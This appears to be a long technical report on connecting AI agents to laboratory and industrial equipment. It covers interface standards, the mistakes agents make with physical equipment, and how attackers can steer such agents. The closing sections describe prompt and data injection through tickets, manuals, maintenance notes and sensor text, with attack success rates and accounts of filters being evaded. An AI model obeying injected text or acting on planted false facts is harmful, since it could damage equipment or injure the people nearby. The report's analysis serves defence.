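A tool server is a program that offers an agent a short list of functions and translates each call into a message the equipment understands. In *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface*, Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues (2025) built one for a Siemens PLC. It used OPC UA, a widely used industrial standard in which a device presents its data and functions as a structured list of named items. The server offered one tool to read a value, one to overwrite it, and one to change it by an amount or a percentage.

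Hofmann and colleagues tested five models on 50 commands each, and the models carried out 90% to 98% of them correctly. Most errors were lost minus signs, so that a request to reduce the motor speed by 10 increased it by 10. A tool server can't detect this error from the call alone, because an increase of 10 is a valid request.

The team later moved the system to a spray-coating machine, where the agent could start a whole process by writing a phrase such as "Apply Coating". The PLC matched the phrase to a sequence that engineers had programmed. The model controls less this way than if it set every movement, but it could still start a process at the wrong time or choose a bad speed.

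*IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general set of servers, covering Modbus, OPC UA and MQTT, a protocol in which devices exchange messages through a central broker. The owner can disable all writes, and the servers return a structured error when they refuse a request. The team ran 870 trials, using fixed sequences of calls instead of an AI model and simulated devices instead of real equipment. All the ordinary tasks succeeded, and the servers handled every deliberately faulty request properly.

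These checks test a command's form more than its consequences. The Modbus server rejects a value of 70,000 because a register holds numbers only up to 65,535. It would accept a set point of 90 or 900 for the reactor unless the owner added a limit for it. Xavier and colleagues also acknowledge that their servers keep no audit log and have no permissions for individual users, so every call runs with the server's full rights.

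At best, the equipment can identify the tool server. Ordinary Modbus does not allow even that, and according to *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026), few plants have adopted the secure version released in 2018. OPC UA can authenticate the tool server and distinguish it from an unknown laptop. But if three agents and an engineer use the same tool server, their commands reach the PLC under one identity. Only the tool server can tell them apart, and it has to be built to do so.

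Security also depends on where the credentials are kept. Hofmann and colleagues put the machines' connection details, including any credentials, in the model's standing instructions, so someone who tricked the model into repeating those instructions could obtain them. If the tool server holds the credentials instead, the model can use the connection without receiving them.

### What SiLA 2 and LADS describe

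Laboratories already have standards that let software discover and operate instruments. One is SiLA 2, a 2018 standard from the SiLA Consortium, which includes users, instrument makers and integrators. SLAS, the professional society for laboratory automation, describes SiLA 2 as a set of core features that developers can extend.

Under SiLA 2, each instrument has a server, either built in or running on a nearby computer. The server publishes feature definitions, which list the commands it accepts, the type of each value and the readings it supplies. A heated shaker might offer a command to set its target temperature and a continuously updated reading of its actual temperature. According to UniteLabs, which makes SiLA software, the server also announces itself on the local network, so a scheduling program can find a new instrument without anyone typing in its address. Finding an instrument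 should not give a program permission to use it, so the owner has to control access separately.

The Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard (LADS) applies OPC UA to laboratory instruments. The OPC Foundation developed it with two German industry associations, SPECTARIS and VDMA. In LADS, a device contains functional units, each of which groups the functions needed for one purpose. In a heated reactor, these functions might include a thermometer, a temperature controller and a timer. A functional unit can also store program templates, run programs and manage their results. The standard also covers the device's serial number, software version, location and maintenance history. A gateway can represent older instruments that do not support OPC UA.

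LADS defines the form of a "set temperature" command. OPC Foundation's *7.6 Control Functions* gives each analogue controller a current value and a target value, both with units and a range. A client can write a new target and start the controller, or do both in one call if the instrument supports it. The controller may also have an alarm for when the measured value is too far from the target.

If a client asks for a relative change, such as 10 °C more, a LADS instrument has to keep the result within the allowed range. If a client writes an out-of-range target directly, the instrument's OPC UA server may reject the value, reduce it to the maximum or accept it. User permissions are also optional. An owner can't assume that an instrument enforces permissions or range limits on direct writes, and should test it with a value that is out of range but harmless.

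### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026. The standard began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia. The preview is open to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Agents built on other companies' models can also use the standard.

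Its central part is a standardised driver, software that translates general commands into the ones a particular device accepts. The driver reduces operations to two kinds, reading a value and writing one. For the reactor, these would include "get temperature" and "set temperature". Each driver also describes its device in a common format, so that agents and devices can find each other across a network.

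Much of what people need to know about a machine is in paper manuals or its users' memories. MHS lets users add this information to the driver as tags in ordinary language. Anthropic gives the weight of a robotic arm as one example. The reactor's owner might write that the contents must never exceed 80 °C and that the vent opens towards a walkway. Users can write the tags themselves or have an agent interview them about the equipment.

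The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file before using a device for the first time. If someone mistypes 80 °C as 800 °C, or a sentence is converted into the wrong numerical limit, the file could contain a false limit that looks official. A person who knows the reactor should therefore check the generated file, especially if an agent helped write the tags. Someone could also tamper with the description.

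Agents can control a device through MCP, a command line or code files, and each needs different safeguards. An MCP call names one function and its values, so it is fairly easy to inspect and record. A command line may give the agent access to other programs on the same computer, perhaps including the manufacturer's software, which would bypass the driver's limits. Code files suit operations that are too long or too fast for the model to direct step by step. They can be reviewed before they run, but no model checks each command during execution.

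MHS does not yet support hardware that lacks a programming interface, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to build drivers into such devices. The Carnegie Mellon team still included its plate reader, which can be operated only through a screen, by writing a driver for it. Such a driver may hide an awkward connection from the agent, but it does not remove the connection's weaknesses.

Two days after the announcement, noze found no public specification, licence or conformance suite (tests that show whether a product follows a standard). There was no written security model either. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no details of authentication, role-based permissions, network isolation, protection of the drivers from tampering, or audit logs. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard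 to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reported no firm date for open-sourcing the standard. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published the specification, a conformance suite or a security model.

The driver's limits may still work well. In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, researchers introduced six faults, and the system blocked all of them before any device moved. But outsiders cannot yet examine how the limits work or test another company's driver against the standard. Anthropic says that when it makes MHS open source, it will release its safety guidance and findings from the preview.

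At least one partner, the liquid handler maker Tecan, is adding MHS support to one of its product lines while also developing another approach. According to Head Topics' *Tecan and NVIDIA Deploy OpenShell for Secure AI Lab Control*, Tecan introduced agent control of its equipment in December through OpenShell, NVIDIA software meant to restrict what agents can access and record what they do.

### The Lab Agent Protocol

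Zhu and colleagues proposed a different interface, the Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), in June 2026. It puts a program called an Instrument Agent in front of each instrument. Despite its name, this program need not contain an AI model. It translates requests into the instrument's own commands and must reject any request that exceeds the instrument's declared limits.

Each instrument has a signed description, the InstrumentCard, which lists its capabilities, physical limits, calibration and the hazard class of each operation. An agent must reserve the instrument before changing anything. The reservation expires unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent cannot block the instrument forever. Results must include units, a calibration reference and an uncertainty estimate.

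LAP sorts operations into four classes:

| Class | Operations | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Emergency stop and abort | None |
| S1 | Routine, reversible and not hazardous | None |
| S2 | Costly, hard to reverse, or using up an irreplaceable sample | A person's approval or a standing policy |
| S3 | Hazardous, such as work with lasers or high pressure | A person's signed approval, plus confirmation that interlocks are in place |

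A signed approval works once and applies only to the exact settings that the person approved. If someone approves heating the reactor to 70 °C, the agent can't use that approval to heat it to 90 °C. To enforce this, the software includes a hash in the approval, which is a short code calculated from the settings that changes if any setting changes.

An agent may also describe a goal in ordinary language. The Instrument Agent then proposes a structured command, which the requesting agent has to confirm, and the command goes through the same checks as any other. The structured command can be inspected and repeated, but it may not match the goal.

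Zhu and colleagues argue that earlier standards were designed for a client that knows in advance which command to send. They criticize SiLA 2 for lacking hazard classes, physical safety limits and reservations, and LADS for relying on templates and being unable to express the purpose of a measurement. They also object that an MCP tool description consists of data types and free text, with no built-in way to specify units, hazards or exclusive use.

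These criticisms come from people proposing a competing layer, and some are overstated. LADS target values have units and ranges, as described above. SiLA's published feature definitions include an optional lock that reserves an instrument for one client, and a SiLA command can specify a unit and a maximum for a value. The criticism about hazard classes is stronger, because a maximum of 80 °C does not show whether exceeding it would spoil a sample or injure someone.

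LAP also has no measurements to support it. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a design with no implementation, and their planned first test would use a simulated X-ray instrument on a laptop. They acknowledge that a laboratory could sign a card that understates a hazard, and that a compromised Instrument Agent could ignore the rules. Addressing dangers that arise from a sequence of steps on several instruments requires another program, the Lab Coordinator, which a small installation may not have.

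### The case for extending existing standards

Developers could add much of what is missing to SiLA 2 and OPC UA. An instrument's description could include a hazard class, and a tool server can require approval before it passes on a command. LADS is the first part of a planned series, so later parts could include additions. OPC UA already provides for encryption, authentication, authorisation and auditing, which developers would have to create and test again for a new standard.

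Agents can already use the older standards. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) treats the functions that a machine offers through OPC UA as skills, which agents call through MCP tools. Hofmann and colleagues needed only three tools for their PLC. For SiLA 2, maintained software is available in several programming languages. Laboratories that keep instruments for 15 years or more have good reason to build on the standards those instruments support.

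The main counterargument is that existing standards have not ended custom work. Zhu and colleagues cite a search for new laser materials across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. Its software used SiLA 2 to control devices but still needed custom integration between the sites. MHS may also reduce the work of writing drivers. At Carnegie Mellon, writing the drivers and the software that coordinated the instruments took about eight hours.

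LAP is meant to sit on top of SiLA 2 and OPC UA, so the dispute is mostly about what to add above them. For now, extending those two standards looks safer for equipment that can injure people, because owners can read the specifications and test products against them. An MHS driver could be a useful layer on top, as long as the limits beneath it do not depend on it.

### One command, from the model to the heater

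Suppose the reactor's owner uses a tool server and OPC UA. An operator types "warm the reactor to 70 °C", but the model misreads a manual and requests 90 °C. The command passes through these points:

| Point on the path | What arrives | A check that could sit there |
|---|---|---|
| The program running the agent | A request to write 90 to the temperature set point | A list of permitted tools, or a pause for a person's approval |
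| The tool server | The same request, perhaps with the agent's identity | Permissions for each agent and a range for each setting |
| A command gateway, if there is one | The request, alongside current readings from the reactor | Rules that take account of the reactor's state |
| The firewall | A network message from the tool server to the PLC | A rule on which computers may communicate |
| The PLC's OPC UA server | A write request from the tool server's account | Permission for that account to change this setting |
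| The PLC's control program | A new set point of 90 °C | A cap on the set point, and an interlock at 80 °C |
| The heater circuit | Electric power for the heater | A mechanical cut-out or a safety instrumented system |

If these points check only identity and format, the command will pass all of them. A cap of 75 °C at the tool server or in the PLC would stop the command before any heating began.

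That cap would not catch a mistaken request for 74 °C. A check needs the operator's original words as well as the command to recognise that error, and in this design only the program running the agent has both. The PLC receives only a number. But checks near the heater still work if an attacker takes over the agent and the tool server.

The other routes skip some of these points. An agent that operates the HMI's screen bypasses the tool server and any gateway in front of the PLC. An agent using an engineer's session may also have permission to change the PLC's program. Code written by an agent may connect directly to the PLC unless the firewall blocks it. Every route still passes through the cut-out in the heater circuit.

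An agent also has to receive information from the equipment. Hofmann and colleagues' agent can read a setting after changing it to confirm that the change took effect. On the reactor, this would show only that the PLC had stored the new set point. Heating the vessel from 60 °C to 70 °C takes at least five minutes, so the agent would have to read the thermometer later to find out whether the heater had responded.

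## How agents cause damage by mistake

An AI agent can cause damage without an attacker if it misjudges what the equipment is doing or how a command will affect it. It may mistake a physical fault for a software fault, act on an out-of-date reading, repeat an action that cannot be undone, invent a value or unit, or combine settings that are safe individually but dangerous together. A single incident can involve several of these mistakes.

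### Taking a physical fault for a software fault

At Genentech, a biotechnology company, an agent responded to bubbles as if they were a problem with its settings. Researchers were using MHS to automate the BCA assay, a routine measurement of the total protein in a sample, which uses a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader together. Genentech published its own account with Anthropic's announcement, and noze describes it in detail.

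The researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speed for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin (BSA), a common protein. Claude had to match an expert's transfer on the same plate as closely as possible. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for BSA, which Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable. The remaining error was about eleven times larger for BSA than for water. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or to detect liquid.

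Bubbles, which form easily in thick liquids, were a harder problem. They make the robot draw up the wrong volume, cause errors in the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and distort the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. The researchers then told Claude that bubbles were the cause and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable liquid-handling instructions.

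Retrying with new settings often makes sense in software, where a failed attempt usually changes nothing, but each attempt in the well changed the sample. Anthropic cites the episode as a reason for expert oversight, because Claude learns about the physical world through text and images and its physical reasoning is limited.

The damage at Genentech was small, but the same mistake could be serious on the hypothetical reactor. If the stirrer jams, the liquid beside the heater may become much hotter than the liquid around the thermometer. An agent that reads "stirrer not responding" as a lost connection might reconnect and keep heating.

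QuEra, a quantum computer maker, found a similar limit when it had Claude work on keeping a laser at an exact frequency. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical hardware. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that a laser specialist more than once stopped the agent from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

An agent can deal with a physical fault if it has a suitable sensor and a known remedy. At Tetsuwan Scientific, which runs an automated biology laboratory, a camera detected bubbles in a tube of reagent, and the system proposed spinning them out in a centrifuge. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay by elmerdata.ai, notes that two accounts of this recovery differ. In Anthropic's version, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan's report adds that a person carried the plate to the centrifuge and back.

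### Acting on out-of-date readings

A sensor reading can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose a reactor's heater is running at full power and raising the temperature by 2 °C per minute. An agent reads 72 °C, then spends four minutes searching a manual before deciding that 72 °C is safe. By then the reactor is at 80 °C. A PLC avoids this problem by reading the thermometer again on every scan.

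*Safe-SDL* describes the general problem as drift between when a system issues a command and when the equipment completes it. A failed sensor or a delayed message can also leave the planning software with wrong information about the state of the laboratory. Calibrations also go out of date, and Chen and colleagues note that instruments drift and reagents change as they age. Settings that worked in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn, even if every reading is recent.

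An agent can also lose track of the limits it was given. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built AutoLabs, which turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. In *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), its lead author said the model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew longer. The team divided the work among several agents, each of which starts every task from its own instructions.

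An up-to-date reading can also be misleading. After a disturbance, QuEra's laser can settle at the wrong frequency and remain stable there, so it appears to have recovered. The control program Claude wrote therefore reports success only after checking the wavelength against an absolute reference. A second thermometer would serve the same purpose on the reactor.

### Repeating an action that cannot be undone

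Failures are unavoidable in a self-driving laboratory, according to Chen and colleagues, so an agent must repeatedly choose whether to retry a step, adjust the procedure or avoid the conditions that caused the failure. Whether a retry is safe depends on the command. Setting the reactor to 70 °C twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding 5 millilitres of a reagent twice puts 10 millilitres in the vessel.

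Repeating a command is most dangerous when an agent can't tell whether the first attempt worked. A pump may deliver the reagent and then lose its network connection before it confirms delivery. The agent receives an error, repeats the command and doubles the dose. Even a temperature setting can go wrong in this way if the tool raises or lowers it by a given amount, as one of Hofmann and colleagues' tools did. If an agent repeated a request to raise a set point of 60 °C by 10 °C, the result would be 80 °C instead of 70 °C.

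An agent can reduce this risk by checking the equipment before it retries, for example by reading the level in the reagent bottle. Checking doesn't help when an effect takes too long to appear. Chen and colleagues point out that curing and similar processing steps have delayed and sometimes irreversible effects, so the agent may learn that a step went wrong only after completing several more that depend on it.

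### Inventing a value or a unit

A language model can fill a gap in its instructions with a plausible number, or copy a number without its unit. If a recipe calls for 140 °F (60 °C) and an agent sends 140 to a controller that works in Celsius, the agent has requested a dangerous 140 °C. A cap on the set point would block that request, but not an error that stays below the cap, such as a lost minus sign.

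AutoLabs has the model review its own protocol before the robot receives it. In one version, the model works through a checklist that includes consistent units and correct transfers between plates. In another, an open review, it looks for errors without a checklist. The PNNL team found the checklist better for getting the procedure right and the open review better for catching wrong amounts of a chemical. But the open review sometimes introduced new errors by adding unnecessary steps, such as extra additions of water.

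The team tested 20 configurations on five experiments, running each configuration ten times. The final version's instructions loaded onto the robot every time for four of the experiments, with occasional problems on the fifth. Loading shows only that the robot accepts the instructions, which could still specify the wrong amounts. The robot could carry out only two of the five experiments in full.

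Letting the model consult earlier, validated procedures improved nearly all the experiments in one configuration but made results worse in another. The team attributed the decline to irrelevant or conflicting instructions in the retrieved text. A number copied from the wrong procedure can do as much damage as an invented one, and may be harder for a reviewer to spot because it comes from a real document.

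### Combining settings that are safe individually

The reactor's owner might permit a temperature of 75 °C, a closed vent valve and a nearly full vessel, each within its own limit. If the vessel contains a volatile solvent, the three together could raise the pressure to a dangerous level. Rules outside the model can detect such a combination if they use several readings at once.

The order of steps also matters, and *Safe-SDL* lists putting steps in the wrong order among the errors that AI models make in laboratory protocols. Adding a reagent before cooling the vessel may be dangerous where cooling first would be safe, even though both sequences use the same commands and end with the same settings. Chen and colleagues describe a related difficulty in soft materials such as gels and polymers, where the same recipe can produce different results depending on timing and earlier treatment. An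 agent that sees only the current settings therefore lacks some of the information it needs.

### How well models judge laboratory hazards

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) tested whether five language models noticed dangerous combinations of sensor readings. The models performed almost perfectly when one sensor exceeded its limit. In 20 scenarios where several readings were elevated but each stayed below its own limit, the models rarely or never gave a precautionary warning. Presenting the readings in a table did not consistently help, and it significantly reduced the performance of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

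The benchmark includes suggestions for simple remedies, such as a combined index, that its designers have not yet tested. To compute the index, a program could express each reading as a percentage of its limit, add the percentages and raise an alert when the total is too high. Domain experts have not validated part of the benchmark's answer key. This matters because several raised readings are not always dangerous, and an agent that warned about every such case would produce many false alarms.

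With camera images, a model has to find a hazard before it can assess it. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on laboratory scenes and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses hazards or raises false alarms. From images alone, Qwen3 scored 0.68 and the older LLaVA-NeXT scored 0. Adding a first step that turned each image into a structured description of the scene raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.22.

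Qwen3's results also depended on the type of laboratory. From images alone it scored 0.73 in chemistry but only 0.44 for cryogenic liquids, which are cold enough to freeze skin. The extra step raised the cryogenic score to 0.87. This suggests that the model could recognise many of these hazards when given a clear description of the scene, and that its main weakness was interpreting the image.

Two other benchmarks test skills closer to those an agent needs. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether a model recognises hazards and plans safely from the viewpoint of whoever is performing the task. It emphasises that laboratory hazards, such as transparent glassware, can be hard to see. *Labference* (2026) tests whether a model chooses a suitable next action after seeing the result of the last one. Claude went wrong at this step at Genentech.

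*Safe-SDL* also reports significant safety failures on an earlier test, LabSafety Bench. Developers have since replaced several of the models behind these results, and newer ones may well do better, so the low scores are weak evidence about a current agent. Testing any new model on both single and combined readings is still worthwhile, because the older models' success on one did not predict success on the other.

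### Damage to the experiment

An agent can injure people or break equipment by mistakenly overheating a reactor or driving a robotic arm into an instrument. An AI-assisted security experiment has already ruined an industrial controller. Limits in the equipment can prevent much of this damage. In QuEra's tests, the agent tried about 12,500 settings within fixed bounds, and none switched the laser to a different operating mode.

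An experiment can fail while every machine stays within its limits. Tetsuwan ran pipetting tests to improve the software that predicts how precisely its robots dispense liquid. The system measured 9,143 dispenses, covering 300 types of transfer and 1,508 conditions. The team found that about a third of the variation in the data came from evaporation at the edge of the plates, so what looked like differences in pipetting partly reflected how much each well had dried out.

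According to elmerdata.ai, Tetsuwan's team already knew about the effect but was surprised by its size. The team began filling wells to a constant volume beforehand, excluding bubbles from the measurements, subtracting background readings and dispensing in random order. Random order helps because the wells for a condition that the robot always tests first have the longest time to dry. An agent relying on the uncorrected data could have adjusted the robot to compensate for a fault the robot did not have.

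Tetsuwan reports that the improved software predicted precision better than the manufacturer's specification did in 33 of 45 test sessions. Anthropic announced 31 of 45, with a probability of about 0.001 of such a result by chance alone. elmerdata.ai calculated that the usual two-sided test gives about 0.016 for 31 wins. Tetsuwan and Anthropic both put the improvement at roughly 12%, so the main finding does not depend on the discrepancy. Resolving it would require the original records.

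An agent can also use up materials that a researcher would have kept. In the Carnegie Mellon pilot, an agent was measuring how a response changes with concentration, and the strongest samples exceeded the useful range of the measurement. Without human input, it discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again. The team had designed the system to make that choice and was using a harmless dye in place of a drug. If the plate had held a patient's only tissue sample, the same decision could have destroyed it.

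Even a command that only takes a measurement can do damage. A microscope's laser can bleach a specimen during imaging, so an owner who gives an agent "read-only" access should check what each reading does to the sample. Lost time can also do more harm than broken equipment. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation software, warns that an error during an overnight cell culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months.

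### What reviews report about accidents

*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) describes potential accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. It compares these laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that safeguards need more attention as the laboratories become able to perform a wider range of chemical processes. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the most consequential safety problem arises when an agent is connected to automated laboratory equipment. Wrong information can then waste materials, produce hazardous by-products or cause an accident.

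That review also notes that work on self-driving laboratories treats safety as a product of software, equipment, materials, people and procedures together. The Genentech case fits this view. Claude chose the wrong response, but the liquid was also prone to bubbles, Claude did not identify the cause from the error code, and researchers were there to correct the mistake. A safer model would have helped, and a clearer error message might have too.

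These reviews help identify hazards but are less useful for estimating how often accidents happen. Chen and colleagues observe that much of the literature consists of platform demonstrations and case studies, which are hard to compare. A demonstration can show that a laboratory completed an experiment without showing how many attempts failed or how often someone stepped in. A shortage of published accidents is therefore poor evidence that accidents are rare.

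### Comparing agents with people

People make mistakes too. The Scientist's *Improving Reproducibility with Automated Liquid Handling* lists uneven pipetting speed and rhythm, rough handling that damages proteins, and contamination between samples. Automata says an automated protocol rarely fails when repeated under ideal conditions, and when it does, staff loading mistakes are a likely cause. In Automata's demonstration, Claude identified a piece of labware left in the wrong slot and proposed a recovery, which Automata's software then assessed.

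Having a person work with an agent does not always make it more accurate. An expert engineer significantly improved the results of the AutoLabs system but still missed an omitted stirring command, values assigned to the wrong plate, and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when the system made its own assumptions.

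In one of the more careful comparisons, Claude tuned the feedback controls of QuEra's laser, and the team then compared its settings with a specialist's, using a separate instrument that Claude had not been able to optimise against. The two performed equally well across most of the measured range. However, the specialist's settings had left a source of noise near 220 kHz that was invisible on the instruments normally used for tuning, and Claude's settings almost eliminated it. The comparison covered only one specialist and one laser, so it shows that an agent can outperform an expert on such a task, but not how often it will.

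In QuEra's best-known result, the recovery program restored the laser 695 times out of 700, usually in seconds, while an expert takes 5 to 10 minutes. QuEra does not report a human success rate for the same 700 disturbances. Claude wrote and tested the program beforehand but took no part in the final test, so the result measures how well a fixed program works and is only weak evidence of how reliably an agent would control the laser directly.

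A fair comparison of people and agents would give both the same tasks, starting conditions and safeguards. It would also need to separate the agent's errors from the robot's, since robots have their own biases, which *Pitfalls and Inherent Biases in Liquid Handling Robotics* (Hambidge, Corless and colleagues, 2026) examines. A laboratory could have one group pipette by hand, a second group write programs for the robot, and an agent control the same robot. Comparing the agent's errors with the second group's would show what the agent contributed.

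To judge an agent's reliability, the laboratory would have to count more than completed experiments. *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends recording unsafe episodes, blocked actions, overspending, recoveries and human interventions. An agent that finishes 98 of 100 runs because a researcher rescued it 30 times is less reliable than its completion rate suggests. The count should also include failed and excluded runs, and weight injuries separately from spoiled wells.

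The rate of serious accidents is hard to measure because a short trial may contain none. If an agent completed 700 independent runs without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a laboratory that made 50 runs a week would have an injury about every five weeks on average. Near misses and blocked commands are more common, so comparing how often they occur in two groups would reveal a difference sooner, provided both groups recorded them in the same way.

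## How attackers can steer an agent that has legitimate access

An attacker who wants to overheat the reactor normally has to reach the PLC or a computer that can command it. If an agent already has permission to change the set point, the attacker can alter something the agent reads instead of attacking the control network. The harmful command then comes from an authorised sender, so neither the firewall nor the PLC rejects it. Investigators may find little afterwards because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

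Many plants can't tell whether an attacker could use their AI systems to send commands to the control system. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Among AI systems already operating in industrial plants, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents did not know whether another 26% could do so. Such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the suppliers documents whether the combination can send commands. The survey covered AI for automation and optimisation generally, so some of these systems may never read a manual or a ticket.

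### A false reading and a false maintenance note

Suppose an attacker makes the reactor's thermometer report 60 °C when the contents are at 78 °C. This kind of attack was a problem long before plants used agents. It misleads the agent, the PLC and any interlock that relies on the thermometer, so only a device with its own sensor, such as the mechanical cut-out, will respond to the real temperature.

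Now suppose the thermometer is accurate, but the attacker adds a sentence to its maintenance record saying that it has read 15 °C too high since its last calibration. The PLC doesn't read maintenance records, so the false entry doesn't affect it. An agent told to keep the contents at 60 °C might compensate by raising the set point to 75 °C, which would heat the contents to 75 °C. A cap of 75 °C would permit the change and the 80 °C interlock would not trip, but the batch might be ruined. An operator could also believe the entry, but might know that nobody had calibrated the thermometer that month.

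The note contains no instruction, so a defence that searches documents for hidden commands will not detect it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) calls this a data injection attack. The false information may pass directly into the value the agent gives a tool, as it does here. It may also lead the agent to take an extra step that nobody requested, in an attempt to be helpful.

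Attackers can also steer an agent through sensor data that is converted to text. *RIPA* (2026) tested attacks on robots controlled by language models. One program on the robot condenses 360 distance readings into a short description of what lies in each of eight directions, and another inserts that description into the model's standing instructions. The attacker overrides the real readings by publishing false ones ten times a second. This requires access to the robot's internal messaging software but not to the sensor. A laboratory that feeds instrument readings to an agent as sentences gives attackers a similar path.

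### Text in tickets, manuals and logs

An agent that looks after equipment reads text from many people, some of them outside the organisation. A supplier writes the manual, a customer may name the samples, and a contractor closes the maintenance ticket. Logs can contain text from strangers, since a system may record whatever name someone typed in a failed login. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks, hides its attacks in tickets, alerts, switch logs and extracts from operating procedures, while the operator's own request is benign.

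Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) report the largest experiment with industrial documents in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*. They asked five models to produce six kinds of document, including hazard summaries from safety data sheets and work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They placed malicious text either at a random point in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The text contained instructions to ignore the task, leave something out, state something false, break the required format or leak information. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 attempts.

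Attacks hidden in the text of the source document, the more realistic case for a manual or ticket, succeeded in 57.0% of trials. The attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and in 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model whose version the paper gives inconsistently. Sonnet never obeyed a command to abandon its task, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials. When the document was a maintenance work order, false information was accepted in 97% of trials across all the models.

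Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact resembles ordinary work, whereas a request to ignore all instructions does not. The thermometer note fits this explanation, although it only gives the model false information, while their attacks told the model to make the change. Their documents were synthetic, three of the five models were small, and no model controlled any equipment. The experiment therefore shows that false statements can enter a work order, but not how often they would lead to a dangerous temperature.

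Tests of agents that use tools in ordinary software give lower attack success rates for recent models, but the rates depend heavily on how the agent works and how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. This difference matters to laboratories because some instruments can be operated only through a screen.

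Later models did better. Anthropic reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The Decoder reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 2.3%.

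Few published experiments test agents that command industrial, building or laboratory equipment, and the closest ones use robots or simulated power grids. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs* (2025), a paper about self-driving laboratories, warns that malicious intent could lead to code that damages an instrument, and predicts that people will find new ways around a model's instructions. The owner of a reactor has to estimate its risk from evidence about agents that handle documents, use browsers or operate simulated power grids.

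### Why filters give no guarantee

A filter checks text before the model reads it, or checks the model's response, and blocks whatever looks like an attack. The simplest filters search for known phrases. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) tested one on a simulated electricity grid. A program standing in for a compromised agent proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials, a rate Rafy chose in advance. The filter let 210 through. It caught attacks that openly claimed authority or asked the agent to play a role, but missed disguised wording and false steps in a retrieved procedure.

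A filter that uses an AI model can recognise more kinds of wording, but an attacker can test malicious text against it and revise. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) automates this with a second model that writes the text and revises it based on how earlier versions fared. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) cites work by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated each of eight defences more than half the time. A defence that stops every example in a fixed collection may therefore do much worse against an attacker who studies the defence.

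Filters are still worthwhile. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of malicious text in security logs, found that commercial-grade models now largely resist the more direct kinds of injection. But a filter can check only the text it receives. "The thermometer reads 15 °C high" is a normal sentence in a maintenance record, and a filter could not detect that it was false without data on the thermometer's actual state.

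### Separating instructions from data, and limiting what follows

Developers can mark the owner's request as an instruction and everything else as data. Models trained to respect this distinction are less likely to obey a command injected into a manual. The training does not stop every such command, and it does little against false facts, because the agent is already supposed to treat them as data.

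A more dependable approach limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted material. For example, the software running a reactor's agent could remove the "change set point" tool for the rest of the task as soon as the agent opens a supplier's manual. An injected command could then make the agent give bad advice, but could not make it change the reactor's temperature. The drawback is that the agent can no longer do jobs that require both reading untrusted material and changing the set point, such as reading today's ticket and setting the temperature it specifies.

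To recover some of that usefulness, one agent can read the ticket and return only a temperature for a second agent to use. This keeps commands hidden in the ticket from reaching the second agent, but an attacker can still supply a false temperature. Checking the temperature against a record that the attacker can't edit would help. In *NetInjectBench*, for example, a configuration change counts as correct only if the device, patch, approval and maintenance window all match trusted records. However, somebody has to keep those records accurate, and they are useful only for work that people plan in advance.

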